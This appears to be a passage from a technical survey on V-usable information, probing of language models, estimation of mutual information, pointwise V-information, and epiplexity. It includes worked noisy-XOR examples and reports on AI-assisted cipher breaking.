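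Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have disagreed about whether mutual information is the right measure for probing. In this method, they train a small classifier, or probe, on a model's internal signals to see whether it can predict a property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun. By the data processing inequality, the signals can't have more mutual information with the property than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing was not meaningful. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded instead that probing should not measure mutual information. They note that giving each different sentence its own number would preserve all the mutual information, yet the numbers would be much less useful than a language model's signals. The second conclusion is better, because a probe's success is informative only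 if the probe is too limited to work out the property without help from the signals.

Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on the direction of the prediction, which is why its symbol contains an arrow. Suppose X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X². The mutual information is 0.918 bits. Logistic regression can't use X to predict Y, because any weight that raises the forecast at 1 lowers it at −1, and Y is 1 in both cases. The V-information from X to Y is therefore zero. In the other direction, logistic regression with three labels can give the exact probabilities of X for each value of Y, so all 0.918 bits are usable.

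Cryptography relies on a much larger asymmetry. A one-way function is easy to calculate but too hard for any algorithm to reverse in a practical amount of time. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product. If V contains all fast programs, Xu and colleagues expect the V-information from the input to the output of such a function to be far greater than in the opposite direction. However, one-way functions are still only conjectured to exist, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. A one-way function can also copy half of its input into its output, which leaves at least half of the information usable in reverse.

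### Three parts of a trained model's loss

V-entropy describes the best predictor in a family, and training rarely finds exactly that one. Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, derive an exact split of a model's average log loss. For a model that receives the whole input, the split is

log loss = H(Y|X) + [H_V(Y|X) − H(Y|X)] + [log loss − H_V(Y|X)]

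The first bracket is the extra loss from restricting predictors to V, and it equals the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to those of the best predictor in V. The second is the extra loss from finite data and imperfect training. Neither can be negative. If the model receives only part of the input, Wang and Dai add a fourth term for the lost mutual information.

The noisy XOR problem gives the following splits, all in bits.

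| Predictor | Entropy | Cost of the family | Cost of training | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the coins, best weights | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 |
| Logistic regression on the coins, always answers 60% | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.029 | 1.029 |
| Coins and product, weights left at zero | 0.469 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 |
| Coins and product, gives the XOR 0.99 | 0.469 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.677 |
| Coins and product, best weights | 0.469 | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |

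Two of these predictors always answer "50 per cent" and have a log loss of 1 bit. Further training would help only one of them; the other needs a new feature. Wang and Dai construct a similar example in which the label is coin B. One system never receives B, another receives it but can't use it, and a third could use it but has not learned to. All three have a log loss of 1 bit, but each needs a different fix.

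High V-information doesn't guarantee that a particular model predicts well. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes two systems whose inputs both have 1 bit of V-information relative to the same family, yet one system is always right and the other is wrong half the time.

For real data, only the total loss is directly measurable. If a larger model reaches a log loss of 0.6 bits where a smaller one reached 0.8, at least 0.2 bits of the smaller model's loss were avoidable. The remaining 0.6 bits may not all be entropy, because an even larger family of models might reduce them. A larger family doesn't always help in practice, since it can lower the loss due to the family's limits but raise the loss due to training by more.

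When a predictor is restricted to a family of models, the V-entropy can be far larger than the entropy. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) studied how many bits it takes to send a neural network's internal signals from one device to another. A compression program needs a model of the signals' probabilities, so the number of bits it uses depends on the V-entropy of its family of models. That number was often orders of magnitude above the signals' entropy.

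De Andrade and colleagues also found that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, signals from deeper layers took more bits to send. Each layer is a fixed function of the one before, so its entropy can't be higher than the previous layer's, apart from the effects of rounding. But its V-entropy can be higher, because deeper signals spread over a wider range and have more complicated patterns, which the compression models fitted less well. In an older type of image network, the number of bits fell with depth. The most complex compression model did worse than the simplest, and the researchers suggest that its greater flexibility made it harder to fit from limited data.

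### What survives of the bounds on error

One upper bound on the error rate holds for every predictor, whatever family it comes from. Suppose a predictor names the label to which it gives the highest probability. Whenever it is wrong, it gave the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so its penalty was at least 1 bit. Whenever it is right, its penalty was at least zero. Averaging over all cases gives

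error rate ≤ average log loss in bits

The best predictor in V is therefore wrong at most H_V(Y|X) of the time.

Half the V-entropy is still an upper limit on the Bayes error, but the error rate of the best predictor in the family can exceed that limit. Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it. The family has only one predictor that uses the input, and it gives label 1 a probability of 0 when X is 0 and 0.49 when X is 1. Optional ignorance adds predictors that always give one of these two probabilities, whatever the input is, but they have higher log losses. The V-entropy is therefore 0.515 bits, and half of that gives a limit of about 26 per cent. The best predictor is wrong half the time, because it gives label 0 the higher probability even when X is 1.

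Fano's inequality can fail when V-entropy is used in place of conditional entropy, as it can with any log loss above the conditional entropy. For logistic regression on the two coins, the inequality would imply an error rate of at least 50 per cent. But a linear threshold rule can check whether A + B is above 1/2, answering 0 when both coins show 0 and answering 1 otherwise. This rule agrees with the XOR for three of the four inputs, so its error rate is (3 × 0.1 + 0.9)/4, or 30 per cent.

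Logistic regression can make exactly these guesses. With w₀ at −0.05 and the other two weights at 0.1, its log loss is 1.001 bits and its error rate is 30 per cent. Making it more confident would raise the log loss, because the weighted sum is largest when both coins show 1, the one input where the rule is usually wrong.

Fano's inequality still applies to the rule. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) states it in terms of the entropy that remains once someone knows the guess. For this rule, that entropy is 0.828 bits, which is below Fano's limit of h(0.3), or 0.881 bits. The V-entropy is higher, at 1 bit, because no logistic regression on the coins can turn the rule's guess into suitable probabilities.

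Adding the missing predictors to V restores the bound. Take any decision rule that someone might use, and let e be its error rate. Suppose V contains a predictor that gives the rule's guess a probability of 1 − e and divides e equally among the other M − 1 labels. The predictor's penalty is log 1/(1 − e) when the guess is right and log (M−1)/e when it is wrong, so its average log loss is h(e) + e·log(M−1). The V-entropy can't be higher than the log loss of a predictor in V, so

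H_V(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e·log(M−1)

This is Fano's inequality with V-entropy on the left. In the example, the inequality requires a predictor that assigns probability 0.7 to the threshold rule's guess. If V includes such a predictor for each threshold rule, the V-entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.881 bits, which allows an error rate of exactly 30 per cent. The V-information then rises from zero to 0.119 bits.

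The same example shows why training on log loss may not minimize errors. The weights with the lowest log loss are all zero and give an error rate of 50 per cent, while weights with a slightly higher log loss can reduce it to 30 per cent. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, argues that the usual guarantees, which assume a family of all possible predictors, are not relevant to restricted families. Zhong's bounds include a term called the minimizability gap. For log loss, it is the difference between the V-entropy and the average loss that the family could reach with a different predictor for each input. Logistic regression can give the right probability at any one of the four inputs but not at all four together, so the gap is 1 − 0.469, or 0.531 bits.

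### Old ciphers and new readers

In autumn 2026, people used AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers whose texts had not changed for centuries. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Carter Church, an AI engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. The letter gives the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September.

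A fairly short ciphertext can contain enough information to identify its key. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so finding the key takes 88 bits of information. Each letter of ordinary English has roughly 3 bits less entropy than a letter chosen at random, which lets a code-breaker reject wrong keys. About 30 letters are therefore usually enough to leave one readable solution. Ciphers with separate symbols for names and common words have longer keys and need more text.

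For a population of such letters, let X be the encrypted text and Y the positions of the troops. When a more capable reader becomes available, the mutual information between X and Y stays the same, but V-information rises because the new reader's predictors are added to the family. Adding the product feature to logistic regression had the same effect.

How much the usable information rose depends on what earlier readers could do. Church told the news agency AFP that traditional methods work but take a lot of time, and that historians have more important problems to solve. The 1809 letter might have taken weeks to decipher without digital tools, so the fact that it went unread for two centuries is weak evidence that no expert could have read it. The information may have been usable all along if V means anything a skilled code-breaker can do in a month, but much more of it became usable in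 2026 if V means anything a reader with very little knowledge of codes can do in six hours.

The new readers bring knowledge as well as faster computation. Schneier (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message*, quotes an account of how the same model broke a message from Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. The model suspected that the message was related to another whose text was already known, and it used knowledge about the messages to guess that the place name "Rosenow" appeared twice in a row. It then wrote software to simulate the machine and search for settings that fitted the guess.

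A reader who knows place names, military habits and the French of 1809 has information about the letter beyond the encrypted text. This complicates the comparison with encryption in theory, where computing time is the only obstacle. One can treat that knowledge as part of the input, which raises the mutual information, or as part of the predictors in V. The definition of V-information allows either choice, but it doesn't separate what the reader knew from what the reader calculated.

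Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because there is less relevant data to help AI with them. A better-informed reader might succeed if the missing data are background facts. But working faster won't help if the encrypted text is too short to identify the key, because the limit is then the conditional entropy of the key given that text.

### How much the measure depends on the observer

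*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "an observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". This raises the objection that V-information describes the observer as much as the data. In the noisy XOR problem, it can be zero, 0.119 or 0.531 bits for the same coins and labels, depending on the predictor family. Someone who wants a particular result could look for a family that gives it.

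Xu and colleagues reply that stating the assumptions openly is "a feature instead of a bug". Estimates of mutual information from high-dimensional data also rely on assumptions about the data, which are often harder to see. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how the input encodes the answer, and recommend choosing V for reasons outside the theory. For example, a researcher might choose linear predictors because the next stage of a system can only take weighted sums.

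These replies justify the measure for comparisons in which only one thing changes. A difference in V-information is due to the features when two features of the same data are compared using one family, and to the families when two families are compared on the same data. A V-information figure has no clear meaning unless the family is stated. Shannon's measures also depend on the choice of input and distribution, but not on the forecaster.

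Assuming that information is absent because one family of predictors cannot use it can have practical consequences. Some methods try to make automated decisions fairer by altering people's data until a neural network can no longer predict a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender. Xu and colleagues tested such methods on three common datasets. The altered data usually hid the attribute from the kind of network used in training, but other kinds could still extract it. The methods had lowered the V-information for one family, but to support a claim that the attribute was gone, the mutual information between the attribute and the altered data would have had to be low.

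V-information can also be high when no learner could find the predictor that makes it high. In the problem with 100 coins, the label depends on an unknown subset. V could contain one predictor for each subset, which gives probability 0.9 to the label its subset implies, along with the constant forecasts that optional ignorance requires and a predictor that always answers "50 per cent". One of these predictors gives the true probabilities, so the V-information is 0.531 bits. Each predictor takes almost no time to run, but there are far too many subsets to test. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that V-information does not measure how much data a learner needs to find a good predictor, and its definition does not limit training time either.

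## Measuring usable information with trained models

Mutual information and V-information are both averages over an unknown distribution, so for real data they must be estimated from a sample. V-information is easier to estimate because it depends only on how well one family of predictors can do, while mutual information depends on the best predictor of any kind.

### Why mutual information is hard to estimate

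Mutual information can be estimated by counting how often each input occurs with each label and putting the frequencies into the formula, but this fails when inputs rarely repeat. The ten-coin problem has 1,024 possible inputs, so almost every input in a sample of 50 occurs only once, with one label. The input therefore appears to determine the label, and the estimated mutual information is close to 1 bit instead of 0.531. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) proves that the average estimate of conditional entropy from counts never exceeds the true value and never falls as the sample grows.

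Photographs and sentences practically never repeat, so researchers train neural networks to estimate their mutual information. One common method takes a batch of n matching pairs and trains a network to give matching pairs a higher score f(x,y) than mismatched ones. The estimate is the batch average of

log [ f(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ f(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ]

Because the scores are never negative and the sum in the denominator includes the matching pair's own score, the ratio is at most n and the estimate can't exceed log n. A batch of 1,024 pairs gives at most 10 bits, however much information the pairs share. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) points out that the method also has to score n² combinations per batch. Raising the limit to 20 bits takes a batch of about a million pairs, which requires about a trillion scores.

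Other neural estimators have no such ceiling, but their results vary enormously between samples. They rely on the ratio p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), averaged over pairs that someone has shuffled so that X and Y no longer belong together. The true average is 1. Suppose X is a random string of 20 bits and Y is a copy of it. The ratio is about a million for a shuffled pair that happens to match and zero for every other pair. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs will nearly always give an average of 0, and about once in a thousand times it will give an average above 1,000. Song and Ermon prove that for one estimator of this type the variance, in squared nats, is at least

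(2^I − 1)/n

where I is the mutual information in bits and n is the number of shuffled pairs. This holds even if the network has learned the ratio perfectly. For 20 bits and 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 47 bits, more than twice the quantity itself.

They also checked whether estimates on images had the basic properties of mutual information. For example, two independent pairs of images should share twice as much information as one pair, and processing an image should not add any. None of the existing neural estimators passed every test.

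Better networks would not remove the problem, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) show in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose a method takes N samples and gives a figure that is below the true mutual information at least 99 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution. They prove that the figure will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats, which is 47 bits for a million samples. The proof uses the fact that N draws from a set of outcomes usually contain no repeats if the set's size is a large multiple of N², so they look like draws from an astronomically larger set. The smaller set has an entropy of only about 2 ln N plus a constant, and mutual information can't exceed entropy. Since the method can't distinguish the two cases, its figure has to be low enough for the smaller set even when the samples come from the larger one.

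These ceilings don't matter for a label with two values, because the mutual information is at most 1 bit. As with the Bayes error, the difficulty is that a sample without repeated inputs can't show how much better another classifier could do than the trained model.

*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) finds that neural estimates can be reliable with limited samples if a few hidden variables account for the dependence between X and Y, and if training stops when the estimate on held-out data peaks. This is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's theorem, which covers only methods that must work for every distribution.

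### A guarantee for V-information

McAllester and Stratos also propose an estimator without any guarantee, which subtracts the log loss of a model that has the input from that of a model that doesn't. Each loss is above the corresponding entropy by an unknown amount, so the difference can be too high or too low. The same subtraction is a much better estimate of V-information, because each loss then only has to be close to the best in V. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

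|estimated − true V-information| ≤ 4R + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

in nats. N is the number of examples, and δ sets the confidence level. B limits how extreme the forecasts can be. If no predictor in V ever gives a label a probability below 0.01, B is ln 100, or 4.6. R is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how closely its log probabilities can follow a sequence of random pluses and minuses assigned to the N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but a family flexible enough to fit any set of labels can have an R so large that the guarantee says nothing.

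With 100,000 examples, a B of 4.6 and 95 per cent confidence, the last term alone is 0.11 bits. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take 13 million examples. The guarantee is therefore loose, but it can hold in high dimensions. For linear predictions of a number, Xu and colleagues derive a version that depends on the lengths of the input and output vectors, not on how many features they have.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the predictor in V that best fits the sample. This is realistic for linear regression but usually impossible to confirm for a neural network.

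### Two models and a subtraction

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, turned the definition into a procedure for language models:

1. Divide the examples into a training set and a held-out set from the same distribution.
2. Train a model to predict the label from the input.
3. Train another copy of the model with every input replaced by an empty string, so that it can learn only how common each label is.
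4. Calculate both models' average log loss on the held-out set, and subtract the loss with inputs from the loss without them.

They also defined a score for a single example, pointwise V-information (PVI). If g is the model trained without inputs and g′ the model trained with them, then

PVI(x→y) = log g′(y|x) − log g(y)

Suppose the coins are A = 1 and B = 0, and the label is 1. The model without inputs gives the label a probability of 0.5, and the model with inputs gives it 0.9. The PVI is log 0.9 − log 0.5, or 0.848 bits. If noise has flipped the label to 0, the PVI is log 0.1 − log 0.5, or −2.322 bits, because the input raised the probability of the wrong answer to 0.9. Nine tenths of the examples have the higher score and one tenth the lower, so the average is 0.531 bits, which is the V-information.

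Ethayarajh and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model from 2018, on three datasets. SNLI and MultiNLI contain sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. CoLA contains single sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Examples that BERT predicted correctly had a higher average PVI than those it got wrong, by 3.03 bits on SNLI, 2.87 on MultiNLI and 2.45 on CoLA.

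In all three datasets, the model began to make mistakes when PVI fell to about 0.5 bits. The paper presents this as a useful regularity, but for SNLI and MultiNLI it follows largely from arithmetic. With three equally common labels, the model without inputs gives each a probability of 1/3. The model with inputs must be right if it gives the true label a probability above 1/2, which is a PVI above 0.585 bits, and must be wrong if it gives a probability below 1/3, which is a PVI below zero. The change from right to wrong predictions therefore has to fall between 0 and 0.585 bits.

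The lowest PVI scores can help people find mislabelled data. Ethayarajh and colleagues judged some of the labels on the ten lowest-scoring CoLA sentences to be wrong. One was the label on "Cynthia chewed", which the dataset lists as ungrammatical and which scored −3.51 bits. But the lowest-scoring sentence, "Wash you!" at −4.62 bits, is also labelled ungrammatical, and that label looks correct. A low PVI shows only that the model and the label disagree, so a person still has to check which is wrong.

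Scores for SNLI examples were similar across models, with correlations above 0.8. For CoLA, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. CoLA contains less information that these models can use, so differences between the models' scores are more often noise.

Repeating the procedure with part of the input removed shows where the usable information is. In SNLI, shuffling the words lowered the average PVI of pairs labelled "follows" only from 1.188 to 1.130 bits. The task is to relate the second sentence to the first, but the second sentence alone gave 0.573 bits, which suggests that the people who wrote the sentences left clues to the label in their wording. In a dataset of offensive posts, the full text gave 0.724 bits about the label, and 50 offensive words alone gave 0.490. Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different language model and got 0.649 bits from the full text and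 0.563 from offensive words. In both comparisons, offensive words alone gave most of the information that the full text did, about two thirds in the first and almost nine tenths in the second.

### What an input adds, and the dispute over probing

People often want to know what an input adds to something they already have. Hewitt and colleagues defined conditional V-information for this purpose:

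I_V(X→Y|C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C,X)

where C is what the predictor already has. Subtracting one V-information from another is not equivalent. In noisy XOR, each coin alone has zero V-information about the label, so the difference between the coins is zero. But if the predictor already has coin A and can multiply the coins, adding coin B lowers the V-entropy from 1 bit to 0.469, and the conditional V-information is 0.531 bits.

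Hewitt and colleagues needed the measure for probing a language model's internal signals. Researchers disagree about whether a successful probe shows what the signals hold or only what the probe can learn. If the signals were plain copies of the two coins, a linear probe for their XOR would find nothing, but a small neural network would find all 0.531 bits by learning to compute the XOR itself. Some researchers therefore argue for simple probes. Others prefer complex ones because a simple probe can miss information that the signals hold in a complicated form. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed counting the bits needed to describe the probe as well as the labels, so that a probe that computes much of the answer itself gets a worse score.

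V-information makes a probing claim more precise, but it does not determine which probe is right. Others can check the claim that "a weighted sum of these signals gives 0.5 bits about the part of speech" because it specifies the probe, which "the signals encode the part of speech" leaves unstated. Neither claim shows that the language model itself uses the part of speech.

A part-of-speech probe can do well just by recognizing the word, because most words have one usual part of speech. Researchers used to correct for this by subtracting the score of a probe trained on the word's fixed embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every context. This subtraction penalizes signals that no longer identify the word but hold useful information from the context. Conditional probing instead gives one probe both the embedding and the signals, then subtracts the score of a probe that has only the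 embedding.

Conditional probing changed some conclusions. ELMo, an early language model, has two layers that use context. The older subtraction method gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about part of speech for these layers, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the apparent loss between them. In RoBERTa, a later model with twelve such layers, the older method showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that the information supplied by context lasted into much deeper layers, and that the information that faded was already available from the word itself. The two methods showed the same trends for sentiment and for names of people and places.

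### Does text help a forecast?

*When Does Text Inform?* tests how well six estimators, including V-information and both types of neural estimator, measure whether written commentary improves forecasts of a series of numbers. Andrews and Mengaldo built an artificial series from a wave interrupted by flat stretches. Each of 1,279 training points came with a correct, an incorrect and an irrelevant description of what would happen next. All six estimators scored the correct text highest. Incorrect text should come second, because 70 per cent of it described the opposite of what happened, and a model can learn to reverse it. The neural estimators and V-information ranked it above irrelevant text, but two other methods gave the two almost the same score.

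On real data, where the text added little, the neural estimators became unreliable. One gave values around zero or below, though true mutual information cannot be negative, and the contrastive one gave inflated and unstable values. V-information, measured with a penalized linear regression, stayed stable.

They also compared text from the right date with text on the same subject from the wrong date. The difference was usually not significant, so the text was informative about the general subject but not about the particular date. Their forecasting models mostly did worse with the text than without it, so information that a linear regression can use won't necessarily improve a larger model. Andrews and Mengaldo recommend such comparisons over absolute figures, since an estimator's bias largely cancels when it affects both sides.

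### Language models as the predictive family

Recent studies use large language models as the family V and apply the subtraction to more than class labels. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) compares how many bits a language model needs to encode a passage with and without the text before it. Its figures were fairly close to a lower bound on the true information for contexts of up to 64 kilobytes. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores a step in a chain of reasoning by how much the previous step lowers its log loss. The score can be near zero even when the previous step is relevant, because the rest of the text may already have supplied the same information. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to remove easy examples from training data.

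Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used conditional V-information in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* to compare ways of describing a person whose opinions a model has to predict. The person's earlier answers provided the most usable information beyond the question. A short summary of the person's values, which another language model inferred from those answers, kept more than 70 per cent of that information in the four large datasets. Demographic details usually added little, except in a survey of political opinion.

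*Mecha-nudges for Machines* measures whether sellers' descriptions have become more informative to AI shopping agents. Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini select or pass over listings from Etsy, an online marketplace, and trained a smaller model to predict those decisions from the text. Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 contained 0.645 bits of usable information about the decision, and later listings contained 0.143 bits more. The largest possible increase was 0.355 bits, because a balanced choice between two options has 1 bit of entropy. Having GPT-5-mini reword old listings added only 0.019 bits, so AI-written prose probably doesn't explain the increase.

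The increase means the decisions became easier to predict, not that the agent selected more products. Frey and Ethayarajh trained separate models for each period, so a difference in training quality could look like a change in the listings. This explanation is less likely because they found no change in a collection of drug descriptions, and several other models also showed an increase on Etsy.

Training two copies of a very large model is expensive, and outsiders can't do it if the company doesn't release the model. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replace the training with two prompts. One contains a few solved examples, and the other contains the same answers with the inputs left blank. The evidence for their claim that the resulting scores are stable is mixed. Scores from different sets of examples had a median correlation of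 0.71, but the correlation was below 0.3 in 23 per cent of cases. The average scores did not differ significantly, but averages can stay the same while the scores of individual items change.

Asking a model to state a probability directly is also unreliable. *PromptNCE* (2026) instead asks the model to pick out the true label from among randomly drawn alternatives, and calculates the information from its choice. This is the contrastive method with a prompt in place of a trained network.

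### Sources of error

Log loss is very sensitive to overconfidence. In noisy XOR, a model that gives the XOR a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9 lowers the estimated V-information from 0.531 to 0.323 bits, even though it predicts the same labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues saw this when they trained four models on SNLI for ten passes through the data. The estimates were lowest after the tenth pass, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. Sorensen and colleagues trained for only one pass to keep the model's probabilities well calibrated. Measuring on the training data would overestimate V-information, since a model that had memorized every noisy XOR label would give an estimate of one full bit.

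Small samples add chance variation even when both models are perfect. The PVI of a noisy XOR example has a standard deviation of 0.95 bits, so an estimate from 1,000 held-out examples has a standard error of 0.03 bits. Zhang and colleagues count anything below 0.01 bits as zero when they test datasets for unwanted clues, but an estimate from a small held-out set can exceed that threshold by chance. With little training data, the models may also be far from the best in their family. Sorensen and colleagues got much noisier results on their two datasets with fewer than 10,000 ratings.

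Imperfect training usually makes the estimate too low, because it raises the log loss of the model with inputs more than that of the model without them, which only has to learn the label frequencies. In the problem with 100 coins, ordinary training would probably leave even a large network guessing at 50 per cent, and the estimate would be zero instead of 0.531 bits. An estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the family can't use the input.

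Some of these errors are visible in published results. A probe given both the embedding and the signals can ignore the embedding, so conditional probing should never give a lower value than the older subtraction. Yet for sentiment in ELMo's first contextual layer, Hewitt and colleagues report 0.17 bits with conditional probing and 0.18 with subtraction. This small discrepancy must come from training or the finite sample.

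An example's PVI also depends on the distribution it comes from. If a model gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the PVI is 0.848 bits when half of all examples have that label, and zero when 90 per cent do. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that "That was great!" can have different scores as a restaurant review and as a film review. For the same reason, the average PVI of a subset is not the subset's V-information. If every example in the subset has the same label, its V-information is zero, because a model trained on that subset alone would need no input to predict the label.

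## Learnable structure and apparent randomness under limited computing time

V-information limits which predictors an observer can use, but it does not limit the work of finding a good one, as the 100-coin problem showed. Finzi and colleagues also point out that V-entropy measures how unpredictable the data remain, but not how much a model had to learn to predict the predictable part. In January 2026, they proposed two measures to address these gaps. Time-bounded entropy measures how much of the data's content looks random to an observer with limited computing time. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much structure such an observer can extract.

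### The shortest two-part description

Suppose someone wants to send a dataset X in as few bits as possible. They first send a program P that gives a probability to every possible dataset, and then send the data in a code based on those probabilities, which takes about log 1/P(X) bits. A more accurate program shortens the code for the data, but the program itself may be longer. Jorma Rissanen's 1978 principle of minimum description length is to choose the program that minimizes the combined length of the program and the coded data.

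Finzi and colleagues consider only programs that finish within T steps, both when they calculate the probability of a given dataset and when they generate a random one. Let P* be the program in this set that minimizes

|P| + average of log 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the average is over the datasets that could occur. The two measures are the two parts of this minimum:

epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|

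time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = average of log 1/P*(X)

Both are totals for the whole dataset, not averages per example. If only the labels need predicting, the program is given the inputs, which don't count toward either total.

Whether a pattern counts as structure or noise can depend on the size of the dataset. In the noisy XOR problem, a very short program can give every label a probability of 50 per cent, which uses 1 bit per label. Adding the XOR rule saves 0.531 bits per label, but suppose it also makes the program 100 bits longer. With 100 labels, the rule saves only 53 bits, so the best program leaves it out and all 100 bits of the labels count as random. With 1,000 labels, the rule saves 531 bits, so the best program includes it. The time-bounded entropy is then 469 bits, and the epiplexity is 100 bits higher than with 100 labels.

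*Financial Epiplexity* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026), a theoretical paper on markets, proves that two datasets can have the same entropy but different epiplexity. For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten have an entropy of 469,000 bits, and so do a million noisy XOR labels once the inputs are known. The labels have higher epiplexity because the program for the coin needs only the coin's bias, while the program for the labels also needs the XOR rule.

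More computing time never lengthens the total description, but either of its parts may grow. The total is never below the Shannon entropy. For a dataset of n bits, it is never more than n plus a constant, because a short program can treat all strings as equally likely.

### Coin tosses, repetition and pseudorandom bits

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from coin tosses. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. "Fast" means polynomial time, in which the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length. The table compares a generator's output with coin tosses and a repeating pattern, for strings of a million bits.

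| Source of the string | Shannon entropy (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | a small constant |
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 | about 1 | a small constant |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | at most 256 | about 1,000,000 | a small constant |

For coin tosses, a short program that gives every string the same probability is the best possible. For the repeating pattern, a short program can give each of the two strings a probability of one half. The pseudorandom string has almost no Shannon entropy, because the seed determines all of it. An observer with unlimited time could use this by running the generator on every seed, but there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds.

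Finzi and colleagues prove that a fast observer can do hardly better on pseudorandom bits than on coin tosses. If the generator turns k bits into n, then

n − 2 − nε < H_T ≤ n + c

where c is a constant and ε is the most by which any fast test can favour the generator's outputs over random strings. The proof turns a good model into such a test. The test accepts a string if the model gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), for some whole number t. At most 2^(n−t) strings can pass, since their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a string of coin tosses passes with probability at most 2^−t. The generator's outputs can pass at most ε more often than that. Adding up these limits for every t from 1 to n shows that the model's average loss can't be much below n. Because the total description is at most n plus a constant, almost nothing is left for epiplexity.

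Running the generator therefore raises time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to about a million, whereas a deterministic calculation can never raise Shannon entropy. This result requires a new random seed for each run, because a program that contains a fixed seed can print the whole string, which then no longer appears random.

Cryptographers already had a measure similar to time-bounded entropy, called *pseudoentropy*. Johan Håstad and colleagues used it in a 1999 paper to build pseudorandom generators. A source has high pseudoentropy if no fast test can distinguish it from some source with high Shannon entropy. Pseudoentropy has no accompanying measure like epiplexity.

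The closest forerunner of epiplexity is *sophistication*, which Moshe Koppel defined in 1988 for single strings. It takes the shortest program that prints a string and measures the part that describes a pattern rather than random detail. Sophistication allows unlimited computing time. Simply adding a time limit would make it almost zero for every string, because a short interpreter that stops after a fixed number of steps could serve as the "pattern" for any string, with everything else counted as detail. Epiplexity avoids this by requiring a program that gives probabilities for a whole distribution of datasets.

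### The assumption behind the theorems

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, and most of the main theorems about epiplexity depend on one-way functions in some form. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P is not equal to NP. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026) describes P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Even a proof that P is not equal to NP might not show that one-way functions exist, because P versus NP concerns the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a one-way function must be hard to reverse in nearly every case.

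In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n variables that satisfy a logical formula. The hypothesis was that every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from constants and smaller factors, it is 2 to the power

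n · log log n / √(log n)

For a million variables, this exponent is still about 967,000 if the constant is 1. The algorithm is faster than would be possible if the hypothesis were true, but slower than any polynomial-time method. One-way functions only have to be impossible to reverse in polynomial time, so they could still exist even though the hypothesis is false.

Even with this assumption, no one has proved that more than a small amount of epiplexity exists. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some n-bit datasets grows at least as fast as log n. They use functions whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. Each dataset contains a random input and the output for one fixed key. A program that stores the key can predict the output exactly. Any other fast program can predict well for only a tiny share of the keys, and there are too few very short programs to cover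 all the keys. For at least one key, which the proof doesn't identify, the best program must therefore be longer than the logarithm of the key's length. For a million-bit dataset, this guarantees only about 18 bits of epiplexity, if the dataset is long enough for the theorem to apply.

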